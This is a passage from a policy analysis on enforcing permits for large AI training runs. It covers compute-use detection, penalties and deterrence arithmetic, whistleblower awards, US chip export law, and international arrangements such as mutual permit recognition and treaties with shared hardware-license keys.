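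That accuracy applies when cloud users cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested what happens when a developer disguises training as something else, and accuracy falls when a run is spread over several cloud companies. Even with honest users, a classifier that is 95% accurate raises many false alarms, because most jobs aren't training. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, 50 of which are training, and the classifier labels 95% of each kind correctly. It will flag about 48 of the 50 training jobs and about 48 of the other 950, so half of its alarms will be false. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask the developer for records, but not to stop a run.

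A more thorough method would cover all data that enters or leaves the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a device on every data cable connecting the cluster to the outside world. The device computes hashes of the data passing through, and the auditor keeps them. The auditor can later pick any moment and ask the developer for the data from it, whose hash must match the recorded one.

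This could expose a developer who had secretly loaded another model's weights into a permitted run. The authority wouldn't have to trust the chips, which somebody might have tampered with. But the developer would have to store all that data, and inspectors would have to make sure no cable bypassed the devices. The hashes also don't show what the cluster did with the data. To check that, inspectors could repeat parts of the declared training and compare the results with saved weights, much as Shavit proposed.

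### Trade secrets and privacy

Most of this evidence would be valuable to a competitor. A registry shows how much computing power each company has, chip-hours show when it is training a large model, and saved weights are the product itself. A stolen registry would also show thieves and foreign governments where the country's largest clusters are.

The authority can reduce the risk by collecting less. Hashes let an auditor check a few samples of data without keeping a copy of the rest, and warnings based on chip-hours don't require access to a customer's files. Inspectors who have to look at code or weights could do so on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions. The authority would still need strict rules about staff who leave to work for a developer, because what they remember may be more valuable than any document.

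Fleet Intelligence raises a different problem, because the readings go to Nvidia, which also sells chips to its customers' competitors. A mandate could require the readings to go to an independent body instead, or limit what the manufacturer may keep. Location checks pose less risk to ordinary people's privacy, since the location of a data-center chip reveals little about anyone who uses it. Customer records are more sensitive, especially if the authority can ask a cloud company what a particular customer is working on.

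Honest companies would also spend time proving that they comply. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that new US export rules were putting buyers who had already passed screening through "an entirely new layer of compliance". He said his company would accept Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. A training mandate could likewise offer longer licenses or fewer visits to owners who provide more evidence.

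### How many inspectors it would take

BIS already struggles to enforce its export rules. Transformer describes the agency's resources as "extremely constrained", and Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*) that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after export. Automatic checks would let a small staff concentrate on suspicious cases. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists this among the main uses of location data.

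The inspections might not need many people. If a country had 200 sites large enough to matter and four inspectors spent a week at each one twice a year, the visits would take 1,600 working weeks, or about 36 full-time inspectors. Following up false alarms, chips that aren't reporting and errors in the registry could easily take more staff than the visits. The authority would also need people who can read training code and recognize an altered circuit, and it would have to compete for them with the AI developers and chip companies it inspects.

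## Penalties for breaking the rules

Violations that inspectors find can be punished only if a law makes it an offense to disable a chip's lock or carry out an unlicensed training run. No known law does this yet. The closest model is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which US prosecutors use to charge chip smugglers.

### The offenses

A mandate would need at least six offenses. The penalties in the table are invented, but they follow the pattern of existing law.

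| Offense | Who is liable | Fault the government must prove | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a covered chip that has no lock | The designer or seller | None for a fine, intent for prison | A multiple of the sale price |
| Disabling a lock | Whoever does it, and any manager who orders it | Intent | Prison and loss of the chips |
| Conducting a covered run without a training permit | The developer | Carelessness for a fine, intent for prison | A fine based on the run's value, and deletion of the model |
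| Hosting such a run | The data-center operator | Knowledge, or failure to make the required checks | A multiple of what the customer paid |
| Making a false statement to the authority | The company and the person who signed | Knowledge that the statement was false | Prison, a fine and loss of the permit |
| Failing to report tampering | The chip's owner or operator | Carelessness | A fine for each day of delay |

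The standard of fault matters most to honest companies. A seller can test its chips before shipping them, so it seems fair to fine it for a missing lock, whatever the reason. But in a cluster of 40,000 chips, some locks will fail on their own, and the cluster's owner shouldn't face prison for broken hardware. An operator that hosts a quarter of a divided run may not know about the rest. Its liability should depend on whether it checked who the customer was and reported the customer's chip-hours.

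ECRA similarly lets the Commerce Department fine a company for any violation, but prison requires proof that the person acted willfully. The act also covers attempts and conspiracies. In one case described by the Justice Department, a man allegedly signed a certificate naming a Thai company as the user of 500 servers. The sale fell through, but prosecutors still charged him and two others with conspiracy.

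ECRA treats a statement to the Commerce Department as continuing in effect, so the person who made it must report any important change immediately. This rule would also suit training permits well. A developer with a permit for 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have to tell the authority as soon as it planned to exceed that amount.

The nearest model for a rule on tampering is the reporting duty in the Chip Security Act, which Asianet Newsable says would apply to chipmakers. A mandate should also place this duty on the chip's owner, who is more likely than the manufacturer to notice a broken seal.

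### What existing laws allow

A willful violation of ECRA carries a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil fine is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The statute set the fixed sum at $300,000, and eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* (2026) lists it as $374,474, adjusted for inflation. This 2025 figure still applies because the White House budget office canceled the 2026 adjustment, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

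A bill in the U.S. Congress, H.R. 5853, would raise the maximum penalty to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction. A committee of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) approved the bill 44 to 0 in April 2026, but it still had to pass both chambers.

These formulas fit sales better than training. A developer that trains on its own chips makes no transaction, so the maximum for a single violation would be $374,474, or about 0.1% of the 145-day run's $278 million computing cost. If the law treated each of the 40,000 chips as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $15 billion. A mandate would therefore have to define a violation precisely. It could also base the fine on the market price of the computing used, whether or not the developer rented it.

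Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent violation. American state laws set much lower maximum fines. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. These fines would matter little to a company that can spend $278 million on one run. But the state laws mostly punish failures to report or disclose, so a legislature that banned unlicensed training might well set higher fines.

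### What violators have paid so far

The Commerce Department sometimes imposes very large fines. In February 2026, it announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, for illegally shipping $126 million of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary (Fortune, 2026). The penalty was twice the value of the goods. In July 2025, the chip-design company Cadence agreed to pay $95 million after admitting that employees had transferred sensitive technology to a Chinese university.

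Few of the people accused of smuggling AI chips have been sentenced so far. In June, a federal court in California sentenced a man to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The maximum sentence under ECRA is 20 years. A Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, according to the Justice Department.

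One of the three defendants in the $2.5 billion Supermicro case has pleaded guilty. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors called a "fixer", admitted four counts in October 2026. According to the indictment, he helped set up dummy servers for a government inspection and lied to the inspecting officer about real ones that had already gone to China. The company's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. The third defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges in March. Supermicro isn't a defendant and says the case hasn't affected its operations.

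Prosecutions also take a long time. Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, was arrested in October 2026 on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, mostly over shipments from 2023 and 2024. L.A. Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes the evidence, which includes bank records and an email in which an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian official that 27 servers had all gone to China. Investigators could probably build a similar case from the records of an illegal training run. But if that took two years, a 145-day run would already have finished, and the developer could have copied the model.

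### When a fine is too small

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine, multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds the gain. If an illegal run is worth $1 billion and the authority detects 30% of such runs, the fine must exceed $1 billion ÷ 0.3, or about $3.3 billion.

For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover is $600 million. The developer would gain $820 million on average by breaking the law, and would still gain $400 million if the authority caught every illegal run. Its turnover would have to reach about $111 billion before a 3% fine was large enough to cancel the average gain.

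ECRA's formula works better against smugglers, because a seller gains only its profit on the sale. If Applied Materials had made a 40% profit on its $126 million of sales, it would have gained about $50 million. A 30% chance of a $252 million fine would have cost it $76 million on average, so the sales wouldn't have been worth the risk. But a developer may gain far more from a model than it spends on computing. A fine of twice the $278 million cost of the earlier run would be $557 million. H.R. 5853 would allow a fine of four times the cost, or $1.1 billion, but that is still only a third of the fine required in the example.

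Higher fines can close only part of this gap. A start-up with assets of $500 million can't pay $3.3 billion, so any amount above $500 million adds no deterrence. Better detection can still deter such a company further. If the authority caught 60% of illegal runs instead of 30%, the necessary fine would fall by half, to $1.7 billion.

### Adding other penalties

The authority could also take away what the developer gained, or the means to break the rules again. The table adds such penalties to the $0.6 billion fine one by one. It assumes that deleting the model removes the whole $1 billion gain, that the developer owns the 40,000 chips it used, that each chip is worth $18,000, and that an idle chip costs $2 an hour.

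| Penalty on detection | Developer's average result at 30% detection | Detection rate at which the run stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of $0.6 billion | Gain of $820 million | None |
| Fine and deletion of the model | Gain of $520 million | 63% |
| Fine, deletion and loss of the 40,000 chips | Gain of $304 million | 43% |
| All of these, and 90 days without licenses for 300,000 other chips | Loss of $85 million | 28% |

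Regulators have ordered companies to delete models before. In a 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, the photo-app company Everalbum had to delete face-recognition models it had built with users' photos. But the table probably overstates the effect of deletion, because inspectors can't prove that no copy of the weights exists. The developer may also have sold access to the model, or distilled it into a smaller one, before anyone discovered the violation.

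Seizing the chips is easier to verify. ECRA already makes a convicted person forfeit property used in the crime and the proceeds from it. But this applies only to the person's own property, so a developer that rented its chips would have none to forfeit. Seizing the chips from the cloud company would be fair only if the company had helped with the illegal run or failed to make the required checks.

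A ban on buying new chips could hurt a developer more than a large fine, because at current growth rates a developer that couldn't add computing power would soon fall behind. The ban would also affect developers that rent chips if it covered cloud services. The Commerce Department can already put companies on its Entity List, which bars exporters from supplying them with controlled goods without a license. In November 2026 it added Megaspeed, the Singaporean company suspected of smuggling, and six others, according to Lau and colleagues.

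The same case illustrates how a severe penalty does little to deter violations if officials hesitate to use it. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted the department, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. The listing came about a year later, after the company became the center of a political scandal.

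Personal liability exposes executives to prison, whereas shareholders bear most of the cost of a corporate fine. A mandate could require a senior manager to sign each permit application and make that person liable for knowingly false statements. Prosecutors should also be able to charge anyone above the signatory who ordered the deception. Otherwise a company could have someone more junior sign and take the blame.

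### Refusing licenses as punishment

The authority could punish a company without going to court by no longer signing licenses for its chips. If licenses lasted a week, all the chips would stop within about seven days. A company using 1.7 million H100-equivalents, as OpenAI did at the end of 2025, would lose about $82 million of computing a day at $2 per chip-hour. After 41 days, its losses would exceed the $3.3 billion fine in the example. An official could therefore impose a larger penalty than most courts ever do, before the company could defend itself.

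Under ECRA, Commerce must give a company notice and the chance of a hearing before it revokes an export license or bans the company from exporting as a civil penalty, but it can issue a temporary denial order to prevent an imminent violation. A training mandate could make the same distinction. The authority could use emergency powers to immediately stop licensing the chips in a suspected illegal run, because the aim is to prevent further training. It would need a hearing before it refused licenses for the company's other chips, because that would be a punishment.

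Refusing licenses can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 H100s and a customer uses 29,000 of them for an illegal run. If the authority refuses licenses for the whole site, customers who weren't involved lose the other 71,000 chips, or about $3.4 million of computing a day. They may include hospitals or banks that have never trained a model. It would be better to refuse licenses only for the 29,000 chips and order the cloud company not to serve the offending customer on the rest. This requires records of which chips each customer uses.

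Refusing a license is least effective against tampering. A chip with a disabled lock runs without a license, so refusal stops only the owner's other chips. Inspectors would have to remove the altered chips or disconnect them from power.

### Honest mistakes and self-reporting

If every violation carried the maximum penalty, a company that had made a small mistake would have as much reason to hide it as one that had secretly trained a huge model. ECRA allows Commerce to set fines according to how serious the violation was, how much the company was to blame and whether it cooperated. A mandate could start with a warning for late paperwork and move to daily fines if the company ignored it. A developer that carelessly exceeded its permit by 5% might be fined several times the cost of the extra computing. Deletion of the model, prison and a ban on new chips would be reserved for cases in which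 a company disabled locks or concealed a run.

The law could also offer a safe harbor, which is a promise of little or no punishment for companies that report their own violations. Suppose a developer discovers that one of its teams has accidentally trained past the threshold. If the penalty is $3.4 billion and the chance of detection is 30%, staying silent costs about $1 billion on average. A reduced fine of $50 million would make reporting much cheaper. But if the developer could also keep the model, it might break the law on purpose and report itself, paying $50 million for a model worth $1 billion. The safe harbor should apply only if the developer stops the run, reports it before the authority finds out and doesn't use the model until it has a permit.

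Owners should get similar protection when they report broken locks. If the owner of a 30,000-chip cluster expected a fine for each failed lock, it might leave the failures out of its reports, and the authority would find it harder to tell accidents from tampering. It would be better to impose no fine when an owner reports a failure promptly and a substantial fine when the report is late.

### Paying informants

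U.S. Congress' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026) would pay employees and other informants for reporting breaches of export law. An award would be 10% to 30% of the fine the Commerce Department collected, or $25 million to $76 million for a fine as large as the one on Applied Materials.

The text that senators adopted, published by congress.wiki (2026), gives Commerce 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if it is, open an investigation. Informants could report anonymously through a lawyer and wouldn't need to be US citizens. An employer that fired an informant for a lawful report would have to give the job back and pay twice the lost wages. Compliance officers and internal auditors generally couldn't collect an award for what they learned at work unless they had reported the problem internally and 120 days had passed. The exclusion gives companies a chance to correct violations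 themselves, but 120 days is too long for a training mandate because most of a 145-day run would be over by then.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. It was pending in the House in June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). That month, the House Rules Committee (2026) posted a proposed amendment that would create a similar program. The bill isn't among the three chip bills that The Korea Times lists in the Senate's version of the defense bill. If Congress doesn't pass it before new members take their seats on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

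Rewards could strengthen deterrence considerably, because a large run is hard to keep secret from the people working on it. If 50 employees know that a run is illegal and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. In the earlier example, a 64% chance of being caught would be just enough to make the run unprofitable if the penalty were a $0.6 billion fine and deletion of the model. Colleagues influence one another, so the real chance could be lower, especially if the company told only a few people that it had no permit.

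The bill's award formula would need changes to work for a training mandate. The bill lists forfeiture among the outcomes the program should reward, but the formula calculates awards only from fines. An employee who exposed a bankrupt start-up's secret cluster might therefore get nothing, even if the authority seized every chip. Fines also tend to grow with the violation, so an informant could earn more by waiting for the run to finish. A fixed minimum award, with a bonus for reports that arrive while the model is still in training, would give employees a reason to come forward earlier.

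## Enforcement across countries

A large training run can involve four countries, each with power over only part of it. Suppose a developer in country A rents 40,000 lockable chips from a data center in country B for the 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run described earlier. An American company designed the chips, and a factory in Taiwan made them.

A's government can fine the developer and prosecute its managers. B's government can send inspectors into the data center or cut off its electricity. The United States has authority over the chip designer, which signs the firmware and could therefore change the lock. Taiwan could refuse to let unlocked chips leave the factory, but has little influence after they leave.

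The table shows how three arrangements might divide the work. None of them exists for training permits, although the first would extend what US export law already does.

| | US export law | Countries that recognize each other's permits | Treaty body with shared keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues the permit | The United States | A, and B accepts it | The treaty body, after A forwards the application |
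| Who inspects | US officials if B admits them | B | International inspectors |
| Who can switch the chips off | The United States | B, at A's request | Any group of key holders large enough to block a signature |
| Who fines | The United States, and perhaps A and B as well | A fines the developer, B the data center | A and B, under rules in the treaty |
| What happens if the answers conflict | The company obeys whichever country can hurt it most | B's decision stands until the group suspends B | The key holders decide about the chips, and national courts about the fines |

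### The United States acting alone

The United States already regulates some foreign data centers this way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires suppliers to get a license before sending advanced chips to any data center that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

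US law reaches a Taiwanese chip in country B through the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The chip stays under US law even after a foreign company builds it into a server, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data center that already has its chips needs a license for the change of use if it takes on a large Chinese customer. This applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

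The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the Commerce Department's measure of chip speed. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the rate in the earlier examples, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rule covers much smaller customers than a training mandate would. The limit applies to "linked data centers" as a group, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work across connected sites.

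The outcome for the run depends on which countries A and B are:

- If A is China and B is Thailand, the data center needs a US license. This resembles a real case. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation said in the Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand, citing the White House.
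- If A is France and B is Thailand, the developer can rent the chips freely. But the operator needs a license to import new ones unless it has an American parent company, because the rule singles out Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil as likely smuggling routes.
- If A is China and B is the United States, the rule doesn't apply. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* lists this among its loopholes.

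A French developer would need a license if it were training a model for a Chinese client, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). But the license requirement depends on who gets the computing power or the model, not on how dangerous the model might be.

To make this a training mandate, the United States would have to require a permit for every covered run on chips under its jurisdiction and sign the chip licenses itself. It could then stop the chips in B within about a week without B's help. Finding out what the chips were doing would be harder. Satellites can photograph the site without permission, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that aircraft need access to B's airspace and that monitoring power use requires cooperation from B's utilities. American inspectors would need B's consent to enter the building.

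The current rule partly avoids this problem by making companies collect the information. A supplier must ask about the data center's customers and their owners, and if the data center won't answer, the supplier has to resolve the doubt before shipping. Suppliers that use the exemption for American-owned companies must also send Washington a monthly report listing each buyer, its parent company and the number of chips. A training mandate would also require details of the model and its safety tests. A developer in A might reasonably worry about giving those details to its largest competitors' government, and B's privacy law might forbid the data center from sharing them.

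This arrangement does not prevent double punishment. Countries can generally punish the same conduct separately, so if A and the United States each imposed a fine of twice the run's computing cost, the developer would pay $1.1 billion instead of $557 million. Either government could take the other's fine into account, but neither would have to.

The data center could also receive conflicting orders. A 1996 European Union law forbids European companies from complying with certain US sanctions, and China adopted similar rules in 2021. If B had such a law and applied it to American training permits, the data center would have to break one country's law or the other's. It would probably obey the United States if it needed new American chips every year.

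If B's government itself refuses to cooperate, Washington can apply pressure in other ways. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule could face import restrictions or tighter limits on chip exports. Singapore answered that it does not "condone companies using their association with Singapore" to break other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). At about the same time, Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Such disclosures could become part of an international chip registry.

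The legal basis for all this is uncertain. The Commerce Department used to advise companies that selling computing power was not an export, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over such services. WilmerHale notes that the bill never became law and questions whether the department can impose the whole rule without it. A permit system based on a model's safety would stretch the department's authority further.

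### The AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act

The AI Overwatch Act would stop American companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also addresses Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers, and the Korea Times reports that the White House added provisions on those data centers. Negotiators included the act in the annual defense bill, along with the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, but Congress had not passed the bill as of early December.

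The Match Act would push allies, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to stop selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China. According to Eastland, US officials would first negotiate with the allied governments and then apply American controls to those countries' companies. Lawmakers softened one provision, so the Dutch company ASML could still service restricted machines in China with US permission.

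Neither act limits the size of a training run. The Match Act could still help a mandate, because a country that can't make advanced chips has to buy them from companies that the mandate covers. But it would do so by overruling the Dutch and Japanese governments, and the United States would need their voluntary cooperation for a shared permit system.

### Countries that recognize each other's permits

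In a shared system, the developer would apply for a permit from the authority in country A, and country B would accept it. B's inspectors would visit the data center, and B's authority would sign the chip licenses. The United States would require its chip designers to include locks, and Taiwan would check that the factory built the approved design.

Aviation regulators in the United States and the European Union already rely on one another in this way, accepting much of each other's work in approving new aircraft. But after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, China and the EU grounded the plane before the United States did, and European regulators carried out their own review before letting it fly again. Countries are more likely to accept one another's permits if they can stop doing so in an emergency.

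An emergency stop for a training run would have to work faster. Suppose A withdraws the permit because of a worrying test result, and B spends two weeks reviewing the decision before it stops signing licenses. With licenses of 6.8 days, the chips would run for another 17 days on average and complete about 12% of the run in that time. If every license needed signatures from both A and B, A could stop the run by itself, and the chips would complete only 2.3% of the run after A withdrew the permit. But B could then also stop the run by itself, perhaps over an unrelated trade dispute with A.

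Double punishment is easier to prevent here because the members can agree in advance that A punishes the developer and B punishes the data center. If both have a claim against the same company, the second country could subtract the first country's fine from its own maximum. For example, if A had fined the developer $557 million and B's maximum was $800 million, B could fine it at most $243 million.

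Member countries would have to share some confidential data to prevent a developer from dividing a run among four countries and staying below the threshold in each, as it could with four cloud companies. To add up the pieces, the authorities need to know who owns each large customer and how many chip-hours it has used. They don't need the model's weights or code. Inspectors from the country hosting the data center could examine those on site and tell other members only whether the run matched its permit.

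If one member country issued permits too leniently, developers would go there for them, which could undermine the group. An agency like the International AI Agency that Belfield proposes, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), could audit each country's regulator. Member countries would then accept permits only from regulators that passed.

Suspending B's recognition wouldn't stop the chips B already had, because its authority could go on signing licenses for them. The group could limit this by having the chips accept B's signature only with a certificate that the other members renewed every three months. B could then keep the chips running for at most about three months after the others stopped cooperating, plus the length of the last license.

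When a developer trains a model in another country, the group's power depends on which of the two countries is not a member. If the developer's home country is outside the group, the host country can still refuse to let the developer use its data centers until the developer gets a permit from a member. If the host country is outside, the home country can forbid the developer to use data centers there, but it can't inspect them. The members could refuse to sell chips to the host country, or ban the sale of models that developers had trained there without permits. A ban on sales wouldn't stop a developer that intended to use the model in secret.

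### A treaty body with shared keys

A treaty could go further by dividing the power to sign licenses among several states. Each would hold a key, and the chips would accept a license only if enough states had signed it. Country A would forward the developer's application to the treaty body, whose staff would examine it, and country B would have to admit international inspectors.

The states would also need joint control over the chips' firmware. If the US government could order the American designer to sign an update that replaced the treaty's public keys, it could take over the locks whenever it wanted.

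Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is one of the best-known proposals. Ansari describes it as one of four linked institutions. The others are domestic regulation, the International AI Agency, and a US-led partnership between governments and companies to develop frontier AI. The agreement is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. In the example, B would accept locks and inspectors in return for a reliable supply of chips. This could appeal to a country with many data centers and no chip industry. But the nuclear treaty also recognizes five countries as nuclear-weapon states, and countries outside the US-led partnership might see a similar division between those allowed to build the most powerful models and those allowed only to buy chips.

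The "pause button" from Al Ramiah and colleagues would set a ceiling instead of judging each run. It combines limits built into chips, tracking of chips and their users, and legal measures such as export controls and production quotas. They argue that all three parts are needed. They compare enforcement to taxation, in which employers withhold tax before paying wages and auditors check the accounts afterwards. In the example, the lock would correspond to withholding, and the inspections in B to auditing. They don't assume that governments are ready to agree to any of this.

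A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by Scher and colleagues, is much stricter. As mentioned earlier, it would gather AI chips into monitored sites and switch off any that inspectors can't check. The data center in B would have to become one of those sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, inspectors would have continuing access at first, use cameras, and repeat declared training to check the results. Members would also halt production at any factory whose chips they couldn't track, so the Taiwanese factory would need inspectors too.

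The draft is the only one of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's taxonomy, *How to Catch a GPU*, that restricts cloud services for non-members. If country A stayed outside the agreement, its developer therefore couldn't simply rent chips in country B.

Two more of the eight, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre), propose licensing large runs and banning the very largest. The table shows how the limits listed by Koopmanschap and Barten apply to the example.

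| Proposal | Ban on runs above (FLOP) | Licensing or monitoring above (FLOP) | Result for the run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² (monitoring) | Banned |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | No separate level | Banned |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ (licensing) | Small enough for a license, but the cluster is too fast |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ (licensing) | Allowed with a license |

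Miotti and colleagues would also ban clusters faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, a limit the 40,000 chips exceed by sustaining 1.6 × 10¹⁹. Scher and colleagues would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, although 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP. Such low limits would bring many universities and small companies under international inspection, so these are proposals for different treaties.

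Few of the eight proposals resemble a mandate that uses chip licenses to enforce a training permit. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, four include approval before training and three include licensing through firmware. Only one, by Harack and colleagues at Oxford, includes both.

Guarantee processors would allow another kind of treaty. Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes two versions. In one, the hardware only proves to other states what the chips have done. In the other, the chips enforce a set of rules, which the states change by signing an update. The rules could require international approval for covered runs at the data center in B, but not for its ordinary work.

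Whether states sign every license or only changes to the rules matters most when they can't agree. If six states hold keys and every license needs four signatures, any three of them can stop the chips by refusing to sign. If the states sign only changes to the rules, the same three can block a change, but the old rules stay in force and most chips keep working. Countries would probably find the second system much easier to accept, but the rules would be harder to tighten quickly after someone discovered a new danger.

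A treaty could deal with double punishment by giving one country the first right to prosecute and requiring the others to accept the result. Protecting confidential data would be harder than in the other arrangements, because the treaty body would learn about covered runs in every member country and would employ people from rival states. As with domestic inspections, the evidence should stay at the data center.

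If B expelled the inspectors, the other key holders could stop signing, and the chips would halt within about a week. B couldn't restart them with its own signature alone. But B would still have the chips and could spend months trying to break the locks, so the treaty would also need a response that didn't depend on the locks, such as a ban on selling B more chips.

### How well the nuclear comparison fits

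The IAEA compares countries' declarations of nuclear material with what its inspectors find. For weapon-ready material, it aims to detect within a month if enough for one bomb is missing. Monthly checks would work fairly well for declared chips. The 145-day run would be only about a fifth complete after a month, so inspectors could catch it before the model was finished.

Hidden sites are a greater problem. Inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear program only after the 1991 Gulf War, and the IAEA later gained wider rights of access in countries that agreed to them. It can also take dust samples, which may contain traces of enriched uranium, but chips leave no comparable trace. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an owner actively hiding a site might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and 29,000 H100s can reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Their analysis leaves out how the United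 States and China would check each other, and what would happen after someone found a violation.

Inspectors also can't learn as much from examining a chip as from examining uranium. They can measure how enriched uranium is, and high enrichment is a clear warning sign, but the same chip can train a dangerous model or a harmless one. A government can recover stolen uranium, but it can't be sure of recovering every copy of a model.

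A treaty on chips might have one advantage over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, since it could disable a violator's hardware. The IAEA can't shut down a reactor, so it reports violations to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Chips that needed foreign signatures would have stopped soon after the inspectors left, provided the locks could withstand a state's efforts to break them. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least developed. An early treaty would therefore have to rely on inspectors to check that chips were switched off, as the MIRI draft does.

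### China's complaint and other objections about sovereignty

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator mentioned calls by American lawmakers to put location tracking in exported chips and claims by American experts that tracking and remote shutdown were already possible. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that there was one.

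The complaint came nearly three months after Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, so a proposal to track the chips was enough to make them suspect. If only the US required lockable chips for training, the suspicion would be correct, because a foreign government could stop Chinese companies' chips. Publishing the lock's design would not remove that objection. Shared keys might, but only if China held one of them and could inspect the design and the factory.

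So far, the two governments have agreed on much less. Axios reported that in September 2026 they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. The American rule on remote access followed in November, just as President Trump was leaving to meet President Xi. A Chinese spokesman called it economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to International Business Times UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. An analyst quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* thought the rule could give Trump more leverage in negotiations. Using the rule this way would set a poor precedent for a licensing system, since a country would hesitate to rely on chips whose licenses might become part of the next trade negotiation.

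Countries that host data centers have other reasons to object. Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit of data-center investment since 2021. Shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to the industry fell by nearly 20% the day after the announcement. A consultant told CNA that the rule would particularly affect research institutes, telecom companies and national AI projects that want to own their chips, while those that rent chips from American cloud companies would have less trouble. The rule may therefore leave these countries more dependent on American companies.

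In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that this dependence is already severe. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 have regions that offer AI chips. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, and China has about 15%. Gomes warns that if governments restrict access without offering an alternative, people will turn to smuggled chips and unsupervised services. He prefers safeguards built into the chips, overseen by an international body similar to the IAEA.

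A high compute threshold would partly address this objection, because few of these countries could afford a covered run. But their hospitals and universities would still depend on chips that needed licenses. Long automatic licenses would make an interruption less likely, and a vote on the rules would give their governments some say. Neither would fully protect a small country if the main key holders decided to act against it.

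### Chips made outside the agreement

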